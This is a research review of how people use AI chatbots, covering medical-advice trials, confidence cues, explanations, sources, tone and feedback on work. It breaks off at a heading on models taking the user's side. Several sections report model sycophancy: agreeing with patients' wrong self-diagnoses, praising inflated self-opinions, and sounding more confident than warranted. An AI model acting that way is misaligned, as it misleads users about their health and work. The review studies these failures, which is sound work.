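The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that a little under half of the control group named one. With GPT-4o and Llama 3, the loss between the chatbot's replies and the user's final answer was about as large as the loss between the scenario and the chatbot's replies. With Command R+, most of the loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

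Part of the drop may come from the scoring. One matching condition was enough for an answer to count as correct, so longer lists had more chances to be right, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The scoring can't explain why the control group beat the chatbot users, since both groups were scored the same way.

The trial supports Bean and colleagues' summary, that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement, only for naming the condition. It found no clear difference between the groups in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. The models themselves were much weaker at this task than at naming the condition, choosing correctly 56.3% of the time on average when they had the full scenario.

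The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. It is unclear whether people would do better with a current one. More medical knowledge would not help much with naming conditions, because the old models already did this about 95% of the time when they had the facts. Any large improvement would have to come from models better at getting the facts out of people or at presenting conclusions. The participants were also describing illnesses they had only read about. A person with a real headache knows more about it than a scenario can convey, but may be frightened or in too much pain to type much.

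### Where the conversations went wrong

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the person's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Thirty conversations are too few for a precise rate, but the pattern is consistent with the drop in the table. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, participants often didn't know what information the chatbot needed.

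The chatbots also misread what people did tell them. Two focused narrowly on a single term that wasn't central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one conversation and "Saudi Arabia" in the other). Two others began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the person gave more detail. One recommended that a participant in the UK call a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

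In the most alarming case, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, to a chatbot in very similar words. One reply recommended rest in a dark room, while the other told the user to go to the emergency department. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes the message that drew the correct advice, in which the user described the worst headache ever, which had come on suddenly, and a stiff neck. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told the newspaper. Sudden onset is a warning sign that a doctor would also react to, but a doctor would ask about it if the patient left it out. Two conversations can't prove that the wording made the difference, since a chatbot can give different replies to the same message.

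People then had to choose among the suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the suggestions would have scored about 34%, so the conversations seem to have given participants very little help in choosing. When a chatbot lists three possible causes without saying which is most likely or how to tell them apart, it leaves the hardest part to the user, who knows less about medicine.

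Some participants managed the exchange well. A few steered the chatbot away from a mistake, and one held back a symptom to use later as a test of the chatbot's suggestions.

### Questions that already contain an answer

Several participants in the trial mostly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" The answer is nearly always yes, since stress can contribute to many symptoms, but it leaves out the other possible causes. An open question, such as "What could cause this, and what would you need to know to tell the causes apart?", leaves more room for an answer the person hadn't thought of.

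*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how far a one-sided account can steer a model. The study used 1,273 multiple-choice cases from US medical licensing exam material, with the language model GPT-4o mini playing the patient. In the standard version, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased version, the patient already believed a diagnosis taken from the exam's wrong answers, chosen because it was plausible and misleading. This patient emphasized facts that supported the belief and played down the rest, without omitting contrary facts. After three rounds of conversation, the model playing the doctor chose one of four answers.

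All six ordinary chat models did worse with the biased patient. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% correct to 73.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 72.8% to 65.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, which is no better than guessing. The share of errors that matched the patient's own wrong diagnosis ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Multiplying these shares by the error rates shows that Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the patient's mistake in about 16% of all cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo in about 61%.

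Zuo and colleagues compare the rate of matching errors with a chance rate of one in three, because each question had three wrong options. This comparison overstates the support for their hypothesis. They deliberately gave the patient the most tempting wrong option, which would probably account for more than a third of a model's errors even with a neutral patient. The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on this comparison. Sycophancy may explain some of the fall, but a model could also go wrong by taking a lopsided description at face value.

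Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy with biased patients by only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Four of the six models did worse when told to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, held up much better, falling only from 87.2% to 85.1% when it talked to the patient itself. But when Zuo and colleagues had it judge transcripts of biased conversations that the other models had conducted, it scored between 63.7% and 75.5% on the same cases. Its reasoning could not fully make up for another model's poor interviewing, which lowered its score by roughly 10 to 21 points.

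All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the result for o1-mini suggests that current reasoning models would be harder to mislead in this way. The simulated patient also held a wrong belief more firmly and consistently than most real patients would. Simulated patients call for caution more generally, because when Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the simulated participants named a relevant condition far more often (60.7% of the time) and did well in different scenarios. The simulation by Zuo and colleagues is good evidence that a slanted account can mislead a model, but poor evidence of how often this happens to real patients.

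Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation of a more recent product, ChatGPT Health, in which some descriptions included family or friends who made light of the symptoms. In borderline cases, this raised the odds that its recommendation would change, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The interval is wide, but even its lower end is a large effect.

### When the chatbot asks the questions

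If people don't know which facts matter, a chatbot could ask for them. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues tested whether three fairly recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do this. They wrote four cases that open with a short, harmless-sounding message. One begins "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". Later the patient mentions having diabetes, skipping insulin and breathing strangely, which together suggest ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

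Each of the three models was tested once on each case, for a total of 12 conversations. In nine of them, the model's first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. Eight first replies contained three or more useful questions, but often in the same message as the advice, so a sick person might stop reading before reaching them. None of the models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply. When the patient opened with "chest hurt", all three began with emergency warnings and questions, so the problem was greatest when the patient's first message sounded harmless.

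A short instruction to ask first and advise afterwards stopped the early advice in all 12 conversations, but only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines at the start. Four hand-picked cases can't show how common such failures are. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) is a broader test of 11 models at 269 points in medical conversations. When the right next step was to ask for more information, models given a brief instruction did so only 33.5% of the time.

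Chatbots appear to diagnose more accurately when they question the user first. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users in the US, who had volunteered to describe their symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead, much as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user. Two of these asked the standard questions that medical students learn, and two let the model choose its own. Clinicians checked the chatbot's suggestions for 517 people who had also received a diagnosis from a health professional. The interviewing versions averaged 27.6% higher accuracy than the user-led one. The correct diagnosis was among the top five suggestions for 77.5% of people who got the standard questions and 72.1% of those who got the model's own, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

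This study, which ran from June 2025 to April 2026, is newer and larger than the Oxford trial, and its participants had real symptoms. Unlike the Oxford trial, it had no group without AI, and it scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses rather than what people understood or decided to do. The result supports the view that missing information makes answers worse. It does not show whether people would have picked the right diagnosis from the five listed, which is the step where the Oxford participants did so badly.

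People also seem to like it when a chatbot asks them questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed a health question of their own with two Google chatbots, one of which was designed to ask for background. They rated that one as more helpful and better tailored to their situation. In earlier interviews, participants valued such questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer. The people giving these ratings couldn't easily tell whether the answers were correct.

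### What clarifying questions do to the person answering them

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what people do after a chatbot asks them questions. Each of the 180 participants worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, planning a trip to New York or buying a smart lock. Every task had three firm requirements, which stayed on the screen. Half of the participants got a recommendation straight away. The others first answered two questions about their preferences, then got a recommendation based on their answers.

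Each person saw three recommendations, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The chatbot might ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that fit that preference but would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
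| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions accepted more recommendations, both good and bad. The gap between the two acceptance rates, which reflects how well people told good recommendations from bad, hardly changed, at 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. Those who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but did not report trusting the chatbot more.

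Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. When the chatbot asked no questions, its recommendation followed a randomly chosen preference, so people were more likely to dislike it. Requests for changes on grounds of taste fell from 19% of recommendations to 11% when the chatbot had asked first. But taste is no reason to accept a lock that arrives too late, and the pattern of errors suggests that the questions themselves contributed. When the fault was in a part of the decision they had been asked about, participants accepted 60% of faulty recommendations and correctly named the fault 23% of the time, compared with 43% and 37% when it was elsewhere.

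Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make that part of the decision feel settled, or a paragraph may look right because it reflects the person's own choice. Their experiment can't separate the two. Participants also didn't have to use the lock they chose, and people might read more carefully when spending their own money. Still, the result complicates the case for clarifying questions in medicine. A patient who has answered six questions about a pain may get a better diagnosis but also be less likely to notice that the advice conflicts with something else they know.

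### Asking why, and asking for help

People can also get some of what an answer leaves out by asking for it. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants could write a request about any part of the recommendation they wanted changed. They asked for more information, reasons, clarification or more options on 16% of recommendations when the chatbot had asked no questions, and 11% when it had, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants may have wanted to know more without wanting a change, so these figures probably understate how often people are curious.

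When people ask why, they usually want to know something narrower than the word suggests. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of research in philosophy and psychology, Tim Miller argues that such questions are typically contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another they had in mind. A patient whose chatbot recommends seeing a doctor about a headache today may want to know why it can't wait until Monday. A general account of what causes headaches would be true but wouldn't help them. The patient will get a more useful answer by mentioning Monday in the question, because the chatbot can't otherwise know which alternative they were considering.

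Students using tutoring software had similar trouble asking for help long before chatbots. Many of these programs offer a series of hints for each step of a problem, from a general pointer to something close to the answer. A 2003 review by Vincent Aleven and colleagues, *Help Seeking and Help Design in Interactive Learning Environments*, describes students who didn't ask for help when they needed it, or asked only after repeated mistakes. Others clicked through to the final hint without reading the earlier ones.

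Both habits make the help less useful. A student who asks too late has spent the time guessing, and one who jumps to the last hint can finish the step without learning how to do the next one. But a student who then works out why the answer is right can learn from it as they would from a worked example. With a general-purpose chatbot, students have to ask for hints in stages themselves, for example with "what should I look at next?" Someone who pastes in a whole exercise and asks for the solution has in effect asked for the last hint first.

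## How confidence, explanations, sources and tone change belief

The reply to the person with the headache may open with a friendly remark, state firmly that the two tablets are safe together, give reasons and end with three links. The person doesn't know the pharmacology, so they have to judge the claim by cues like these. A cue helps only if it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Some cues raise people's trust without meeting that condition.

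### Confident wording and length

Researchers can often measure a language model's confidence without asking it. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so the probability it gave its chosen option on a multiple-choice question is a measure of its confidence. Users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this information the text conveys. In the study, 122 people in the US each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

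The researchers then paired right answers with wrong ones and measured how often the right one had the higher confidence score. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities put the right answer higher in 75% to 78% of pairs, but the participants' estimates did so in only 59% to 60%.

Participants also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered a wide range of model confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so anyone used to better answers would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

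Another 179 people saw explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", in three lengths. With GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest gave no reasons and were about nine words long. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident, as one would hope, but also when the explanation was longer. The extra length didn't help them spot errors. They rated the right answer higher than the wrong one in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% when the model gave no reasons, and the analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

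Steyvers and colleagues next picked out the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at judging which answers were right. But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because knowing when to doubt the model didn't tell them the right answer. Across the exam questions, they chose the model's option 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's option was right in 39% of those cases. Doubt is more useful to someone who can check the answer elsewhere, for example by calling a pharmacist.

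The paper offers two untested explanations for why the text sounds more confident than the model's probabilities indicate. One is that developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people prefer long, detailed answers. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

### What a hedge does

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Every percentage in the paper's list is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small gaps mean little. But the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is 32 points, which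 a designer would find hard to predict.

In an early experiment on hedges, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw replies collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, half of which were wrong. In two of those groups, half the replies opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

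| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges made people more accurate, even though the researchers had placed them at random, so a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges probably helped because they made people trust the AI less, and people without the AI, who nearly all searched the internet, did better than those with it. In the group that saw first-person hedges, people were about as accurate when a reply was hedged (75.7%) as when it wasn't (73.6%), which suggests that the hedges made them more careful in general. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly cast doubt on correct answers.

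Kim and colleagues emphasize that first-person hedges had significant effects and impersonal ones didn't, but neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly between the two hedged groups. Participants' desire to use the system did differ, averaging 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.36 with impersonal ones and 3.25 with none. A company could therefore lose users by adding first-person hedges, even though these seemed to help users most.

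### Why the confidence cue has to be calibrated

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". If it marks 63 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones "sure", then "sure" answers are right 91% of the time (63 of 69) and "unsure" ones 23% of the time (7 of 31), so a reader can use the labels to decide which answers to check. Now suppose it marks 63 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones "sure". Answers with either label are then right 70% of the time, so a reader would be wrong to trust the "sure" ones more, but couldn't tell from a single answer which of the two systems they were using.

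A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be right. To help people choose which answers to check, the score also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If an AI gave 100 answers, all with 70% confidence, and 70 were right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help anyone choose which to check.

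Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how wrong confidence labels on AI advice affect people's accuracy. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten. On eight puzzles the confidence label matched the advice, with right advice marked high and wrong advice marked low. On seven the labels were reversed, and on the other five the label was medium. Advice with a matching label raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, while advice with a reversed label raised it by 2.

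Reversed confidence labels led people both to accept wrong advice and to reject correct advice. People abandoned right answers for wrong advice more often when the AI sounded sure. Those who first got a puzzle wrong mostly rejected correct advice given with low confidence, but mostly accepted it when the confidence was high.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed the mismatch, because they rated advice as slightly more useful when its label fit (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Whether the label showed high or low confidence made a bigger difference to the ratings (2.48 against 1.87). A simpler explanation is that people followed the labels, which helped when the labels were right. Each puzzle also had the same label for everyone, so differences between the puzzles could explain some of the gap in accuracy.

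Other evidence suggests that most people don't notice miscalibration. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, by Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third, and the groups adopted 40%, 57% and 70% of its advice respectively. The advice improved people's accuracy by 11.9 points when the AI's confidence was calibrated, but by only 6.5 points when it was underconfident and 7.2 when it was overconfident. Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognized the problem.

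Li and colleagues then told a new set of participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback on each practice answer. About three-quarters recognized the miscalibration. But participants trusted the AI's answers less, even though these were as accurate as before, and rejected more good advice. Their results were no better overall. They could in principle have corrected the AI's confidence scores by adding or subtracting ten points, but they seem to have treated inaccurate scores as a sign of bad answers.

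### Whether models' confidence tracks correctness

Recent tests suggest that how confident a model sounds is not a reliable guide to whether it is right. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering, and had another model rate how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. A small DeepSeek model got 64% of a set of multi-step puzzles right and 6% of a set of very hard expert questions, but its reasoning sounded about equally decisive on both (0.67 and 0.68). Training models to reason did not by itself bring their wording closer to their internal confidence. The models were openly available and mostly small, and the best current systems may do better.

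Users can also ask a model how sure it is, but the reply may not reflect its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports that when models could later commit to their answer or decline to give one, their stated confidence predicted that choice much better than it predicted correctness. The pattern also appeared in four reasoning models. The probabilities that models assign to their words were more closely tied to correctness, but chatbots don't usually display them.

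*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) is more positive about asking a model how confident it is, and finds that this works about as well as methods that use more resources. But two equivalent ways of asking can produce noticeably different scores for the same answer. Checking whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because it can repeat a mistake. The paper recommends using stated confidence to decide what to check, and warns that displaying it can give false reassurance. The person with the headache has good reason to call the pharmacist if the model says it is 60% sure, and shouldn't skip the call just because it says 95%.

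### Explanations

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers, and readers often take these as an account of how the chatbot reached the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine of 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT did so. But a model can also write reasons for an answer that someone gives it. To prepare materials for their main experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer to each of 12 questions was correct. It produced an explanation every time, and nine of the 12 contained no contradictions.

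In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI had been more accurate than the people in many experiments on whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. Those experiments had seemed to show that explanations do help, as researchers had hoped for years. In one on fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, the AI alone 87% and the two together 75%, so people working with the AI would have scored higher if they had agreed with it more often.

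Bansal and colleagues chose questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people who saw the recommendation and confidence scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the AI's choice scored 88%. Explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

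Book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's choice improved people's accuracy by about 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. People found most of these reviews easy by themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. They add that other differences between the tasks could also be responsible.

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, with replies from a fictional chatbot that was right on half. Each reply had an explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible than the right ones. This is why two of the gaps below are negative.

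| Form of the reply | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the paper reports no significant difference between the two. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, and this difference was significant.

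Whether chatbots should give sources alone or add an explanation may depend on how often they are right. In the experiment, where the AI was right 50% of the time, people scored 53% with sources alone and 52% with both. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would score 69% with sources alone and 74% with both, because with sources alone they would lose more by doubting right answers than they gained by catching wrong ones. On these figures, giving both is better once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, though people might behave differently with a more accurate AI.

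Explanations don't always raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were about equally confident in their decisions (5.7 to 5.8 out of 7) whether they saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation.

### Sources and contradictions

Readers can use a link to check the evidence for an answer, or they may take its presence as a sign that evidence exists. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, some participants compared the linked pages with the answer and relied on the pages when the two differed. Others found an answer more credible simply because it had links, and one called the absence of links a "red flag".

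Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them and 20% when there were none. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so opening links may not explain the whole difference. Even people who opened a link gave the AI's wrong answer 63% of the time. The researchers had checked that every link was real and relevant. Invented or irrelevant links could make an answer more credible without giving a careful reader any useful evidence.

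Explanations and sources also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. After a wrong answer with neither, 65% wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 26% after a wrong answer with both. In the think-aloud study, participants made 47 second attempts at a question by asking ChatGPT for more. They changed from a wrong answer to a right one three times and otherwise kept their answer, but their confidence rose 19 times and fell eight times.

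People were less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but they still agreed 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. One explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Kim and colleagues found only three contradictory explanations in their materials and hadn't planted them, so those particular questions may also have been easier to doubt.

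An explanation can help when it contains something the reader can check. A rough division is enough to check the population figures. Another question in the think-aloud study was how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted the answer until a source revealed the mistake. Someone who plays Go might have noticed it immediately. If a chatbot tells the person with the headache that two drugs don't compete for the same liver enzyme, they can't check that from what they know, and the detail may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

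Even an explanation that reveals uncertainty may not make people more accurate. When the AI's confidence was low, Bansal and colleagues also gave people the case for its second choice. People then agreed with the AI less on those questions, but didn't become more accurate overall. As with the exam questions in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, they needed to be able to find the right answer as well as doubt the AI's.

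### Conversational tone

A friendly, personal reply can make a false claim more believable. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list, received false information written more conversationally for some people than for others, and rated the chatbot's credibility.

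People who got more conversational replies were more likely to find the information credible, even when it was absurd, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar link the effect to a common belief that machines lack human intuition and judgement. People held this belief less strongly when the chatbot was conversational. Sundar adds that a reply written for a person's own question seems tailored to it.

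All the replies were false, so the experiment shows that tone can increase belief in wrong answers, but it doesn't show whether tone also increases belief in right ones. If it does, people who talk to a friendly chatbot will accept more of its answers, right or wrong, much as they do when a chatbot explains its answers. Whether training a model to be warmer also makes it less accurate is a separate question.

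Liao and Sundar also tested a tool that let people see whether a reply had evidence behind it. Some participants had to press a button to check before continuing, and others could choose whether to press it. A third group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, and the rest saw neither. Nearly half of those given the choice checked. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Those who chose to check may have been more sceptical from the start.

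Half is a higher rate than in the experiment with links, where people opened at least one link in 26% of the replies that had them. But Liao and Sundar's participants had only one reply to check and a button for checking it. People who ask a chatbot ten questions a day may not press it each time.

### Which cues carry information

A reader can notice at a glance most of the cues that raise trust, but these cues are weak evidence of whether an answer is right.

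| Cue | Effect on people | Connection with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | Strong rise in trust | Depends on the model's calibration, which readers rarely detect |
| Length | Rise in trust | None found |
| Having an explanation | More agreement, right or wrong | Weak, since models can also justify wrong answers |
| Having links | Rise in confidence | None by itself |
| What the linked pages contain | Fewer errors among those who look | Strong if the pages are accurate and relevant |
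| A contradiction in the explanation | Less agreement with wrong answers | Strong when present |
| Conversational tone | More belief in false claims | No reason to expect any |

Confident wording is the only quick cue that could become a good guide, because developers could tie it to a measure that tracks correctness. They have no such measure for length or friendliness. For now, readers can't easily tell whether a particular chatbot is more likely to be right when it says "I'm sure."

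Readers learn much more from finding a contradiction in an explanation than from finding none. In the materials that Kim and colleagues prepared in 2025, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. A reader who found a contradiction could safely reject the answer. If a careful reader found none, the chance that the answer was right would rise only from 50% to 57%, because 12 right answers and nine wrong ones would remain.

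## What happens when people ask AI to judge their own work or conduct

People who ask a chatbot whether their essay is good, or whether they were right to shout at their sister, usually hope it will say yes. That makes them more inclined to believe a favourable reply, and the chatbot may also be more likely to give one.

That tendency comes partly from training, because developers usually adjust language models using people's ratings of the models' replies. They often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people will like, and then reward the language model for replies that the preference model scores highly. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a review of this kind of training, points out that assuming the user is right can make a reply seem more helpful.

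Flattery is also harder to detect than a factual error. A pharmacist can correct a wrong claim about a drug, but people can't look up whether they owe their sister an apology.

Flattery makes praise less informative. Suppose half of submitted essays are good. A candid reviewer praises 90% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones, so an essay they praise has an 82% chance of being good. A flattering reviewer praises 98% of the good ones and 80% of the weak ones, so an essay they praise has only a 55% chance of being good. The flatterer's criticism is still worth taking seriously, because an essay they criticize has a 91% chance of being weak.

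In tests of Google's Gemini models, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found the most sycophancy when users asked for confirmation of an inflated opinion of themselves. Responses to these requests scored nearly twice as high for sycophancy as responses to unethical proposals.

### Feedback on work

Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, tested whether people work differently when they believe their feedback comes from a person. At the MIT Media Lab, they ran a four-part online tutorial on making pictures with code, and analysed results from 148 adults. After each part, participants submitted their code and received comments on its technical quality and visual design. One participant learned that their triangle would appear as a single point because all six of its coordinates were the same number. Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote all the comments from the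 same instructions, which asked for both encouragement and correction.

One group knew the comments came from AI and got them after five seconds. A second group also knew this but waited 60 seconds. The third group waited 60 seconds too, but the researchers told them a human teaching assistant had written the comments. Comparing the second and third groups separates the effect of being told a human wrote the comments from the effect of waiting.

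Of the 50 people in the third group, 23 did not believe the label. The 27 who believed it or were unsure spent an average of 948 seconds on each part of the tutorial, 28% longer than the 741 seconds in the AI group with the same wait. This difference was statistically significant by the usual standard, but not by the stricter one that Morris and Maes had set in advance because they were testing five outcomes. These 27 people did not write measurably longer or more complex programs, or rate the comments as significantly more helpful (4.44 out of 5, compared with 4.21).

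The sceptics did worse than people who knew they were getting AI feedback. They wrote shorter and simpler programs, and 26% said they had skimmed the comments, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups.

These comparisons are weaker than they look because Morris and Maes randomly assigned the label, but not whether people believed it. They asked about belief only after the tutorial, so people who had enjoyed it may have been readier to think a person had helped them. Believers and sceptics had similar experience and attitudes beforehand, but the groups were small, so this is only limited reassurance. Based on a rough calculation from the paper's effect sizes, everyone given the human label averaged about 745 seconds, almost the same as the AI group. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the human label made people work longer on average. The claim on the project page, MIT Media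 Lab's *Same Feedback, Different Source*, that users "invest significantly less effort" with AI feedback is too strong.

Waiting had a clearer effect. People who waited 60 seconds for AI comments wrote more complex programs than those who waited five, and this result met the stricter standard. Morris and Maes suggest that the pause may have given people time to reflect, although two participants thought something had broken.

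Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*, studied students' opinions of feedback rather than their effort. They recruited 91 psychology students at a UK university and analysed responses from 82. Each student saw three short comments on their own answer to a statistics exercise. A teaching assistant wrote one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote another, and the third was the teaching assistant's comment revised by Claude. Students rated the comments from 1 to 5, before and after learning who had written them.

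| | AI | Teaching assistant | Assistant's comment revised by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, before and after | 4.12, 4.03 | 3.17, 3.25 | 4.03, 3.99 |
| Genuineness, before and after | 4.11, 3.67 | 3.19, 3.32 | 3.82, 3.84 |
| Credibility of the source, after | 3.28 | 4.18 | 4.04 |

The students found the AI's comments more useful than the assistant's even when they knew the source, yet they rated the assistant as much more credible. Learning that AI had written a comment made it seem less genuine but not significantly less useful. When the AI had revised an assistant's comment, students rated the source almost as credible as the assistant alone. Only 32 of the 82 students correctly identified the AI's comments, slightly more than the one in three expected from guessing.

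The comparison may have been unfair to the assistants. Each marked about 30 students' work, while the AI had a model answer to copy from and instructions to give elaborate feedback. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure whether students used the comments to improve their answers.

Studies that measure learning find smaller differences between AI and human feedback than these opinions might suggest. In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), students who got AI feedback learned about as much as those who got feedback from an educator, and the two groups did not differ significantly in the time they spent. Morris and Maes cite Kaliisa and colleagues' review of 41 studies, which also found no significant overall difference in learning, although students tended to view human feedback more favourably. So a student's opinion of a feedback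 source is weak evidence of how much they will learn from it.

### How often models take the user's side

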